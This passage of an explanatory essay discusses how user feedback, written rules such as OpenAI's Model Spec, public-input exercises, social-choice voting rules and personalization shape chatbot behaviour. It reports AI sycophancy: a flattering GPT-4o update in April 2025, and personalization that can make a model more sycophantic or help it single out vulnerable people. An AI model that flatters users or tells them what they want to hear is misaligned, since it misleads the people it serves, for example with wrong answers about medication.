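The best-known campaign of this kind bypassed votes and ratings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users found the new model cold. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours after a flood of requests for it from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers got the model back.

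The protest led the company to change which model people could use, without retraining anything. Its later effects also depended on the company's staff. OpenAI (2026) explained that these users had wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It says their feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new settings that let users choose a friendly style or adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

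In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that could be several hundred thousand people. If the figure counts free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, it also understates the model's popularity among those who could.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second revolt, partly over the newer model's comparatively cold personality, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Less than a month later, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it withdrew GPT-5.1, one of the models that the first protest had influenced. But OpenAI kept adjusting its models' tone, and describes GPT-5.3 Instant as a direct response to users' feedback on tone and conversational flow.

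The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its withdrawal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held a question-and-answer session, supporters filled it with requests for the model's return. One proposed that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive and keep the training data and methods secret. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

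The protesters had real but limited influence. They won six months of access to GPT-4o and probably a warmer successor, but OpenAI kept control of the model itself. The protesters were also a self-selected group, defending the model whose flattery had caused trouble in April 2025. A company that listened only to the loudest complaints would learn little about users who had found GPT-4o too agreeable.

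Attachment to a familiar model may explain users' distress as much as a taste for warmth does. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, describes similar distress over a much later model, whose fans called its replacement inferior.

### Rules written by the developer

A company can write down how its system should behave and train the system to comply, whatever users reward. OpenAI has published such a document, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI argues that the document gives staff a common standard for training and testing, and gives outsiders something definite to criticise. A written rule can also protect users from the effects of their own ratings. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version bars the model from saying what it thinks people want to hear.

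The main objection is that the company decides alone. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers who build on its models direct them within those limits, and users direct them within whatever room developers leave. Users can override many of the defaults but have no vote on the limits.

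A rule also has no effect if developers ignore it in training or testing. The Spec already included a warning against sycophancy in February 2025, but that didn't prevent the flattering update two months later. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

The October update reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and dropped most of its rules about style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version broadly similar to the old one but objects that some of the removed or reduced passages, on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, were not matters of style. The dispute affects how human-like an assistant should be. If kindness is only a tone, a company can leave it to a setting. But if it is part of how the assistant decides what to do, a user who asks for bluntness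 should still get considerate advice.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models, puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Written principles can also become part of the reward, as in Anthropic's training against sycophancy, though a language model still has to interpret them.

### Public input

The public could help write a chatbot's rules. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's version, and was about as capable. The lasting effect on Anthropic's products was small. The company added one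 principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several contentious requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI also had a language model rank the replies according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

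The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The participants never read the Spec, and the model that applied it had learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model suggested new wording and checked whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, including that people wanted the system to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But having a researcher read the responses would be too slow for a much larger group.

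The best argument for such exercises is that, as OpenAI itself says, no single company should define good behaviour for everyone. They can also reveal what people want on reflection, because participants give reasons instead of reacting to a reply made for them. The main objection is that the company still controls both what participants judge and what changes as a result. OpenAI chose the requests and wrote the replies, and its internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

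LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the collective alignment exercise led to new guidance on political content. OpenAI rejected or postponed other proposals, partly because people judging one reply at a time wouldn't consider risks such as mass political persuasion. That concern is reasonable, since a reply that is harmless in one conversation can cause harm when repeated in a million. But because OpenAI could reject proposals, the public's input was only advisory.

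### Formal social choice

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, offers a more explicit way to pool preferences. Its supporters argue that every preference-trained model already uses a voting rule, so developers should choose that rule deliberately. The choice makes a large difference in the three-group example:

| How the system chooses its style | Replies in the user's favourite style | Replies in the user's least favourite style |
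|---|---|---|
| One reward model, β = 0.1 | 31% | 3% |
| Always the winner of head-to-head votes (warm) | 55% | 45% |
| Each style as often as people rank it first | 42% | 33% |
| Each user's own favourite | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary reward model does worst at giving people their favourite, but it almost never gives them what they like least. Mathematics can be used to describe this trade-off, but not to decide which result is fairer.

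The main objection, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* attributes to Dai and Fleisig, is that chatbot replies aren't much like candidates in an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a model can write endless replies that differ by degrees, and the model changes as the votes come in. A theorem about three candidates may therefore have little bearing on real training.

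The theory has mostly helped researchers diagnose existing methods. Meta still used the standard Bradley–Terry formula for its social chatbot, so it also used the voting rule built into that formula.

### Personalization

The best argument for personalization, the last row of the table, is that it avoids the conflict by giving people with different tastes different styles. ChatGPT's warmth settings, which followed directly from the protests, are a simple version. The October 2026 Spec goes further by explaining how the model should use past conversations and saved memories to work out what a person wants.

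The table is based on two assumptions, that the system knows each user's taste and that satisfying it does no harm, and either can be wrong. Knowing more about a user can make a model more sycophantic or help it single out vulnerable people, as the chatbot did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Extra warmth can also make a model less accurate, so a user who asks only for friendliness may get wrong answers about their medication.

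Personalization also leaves the company to decide what people can adjust and what the defaults are. In its account of the 2025 survey, OpenAI calls a model's defaults powerful. Anyone who never opens the settings menu gets the style the company chose.
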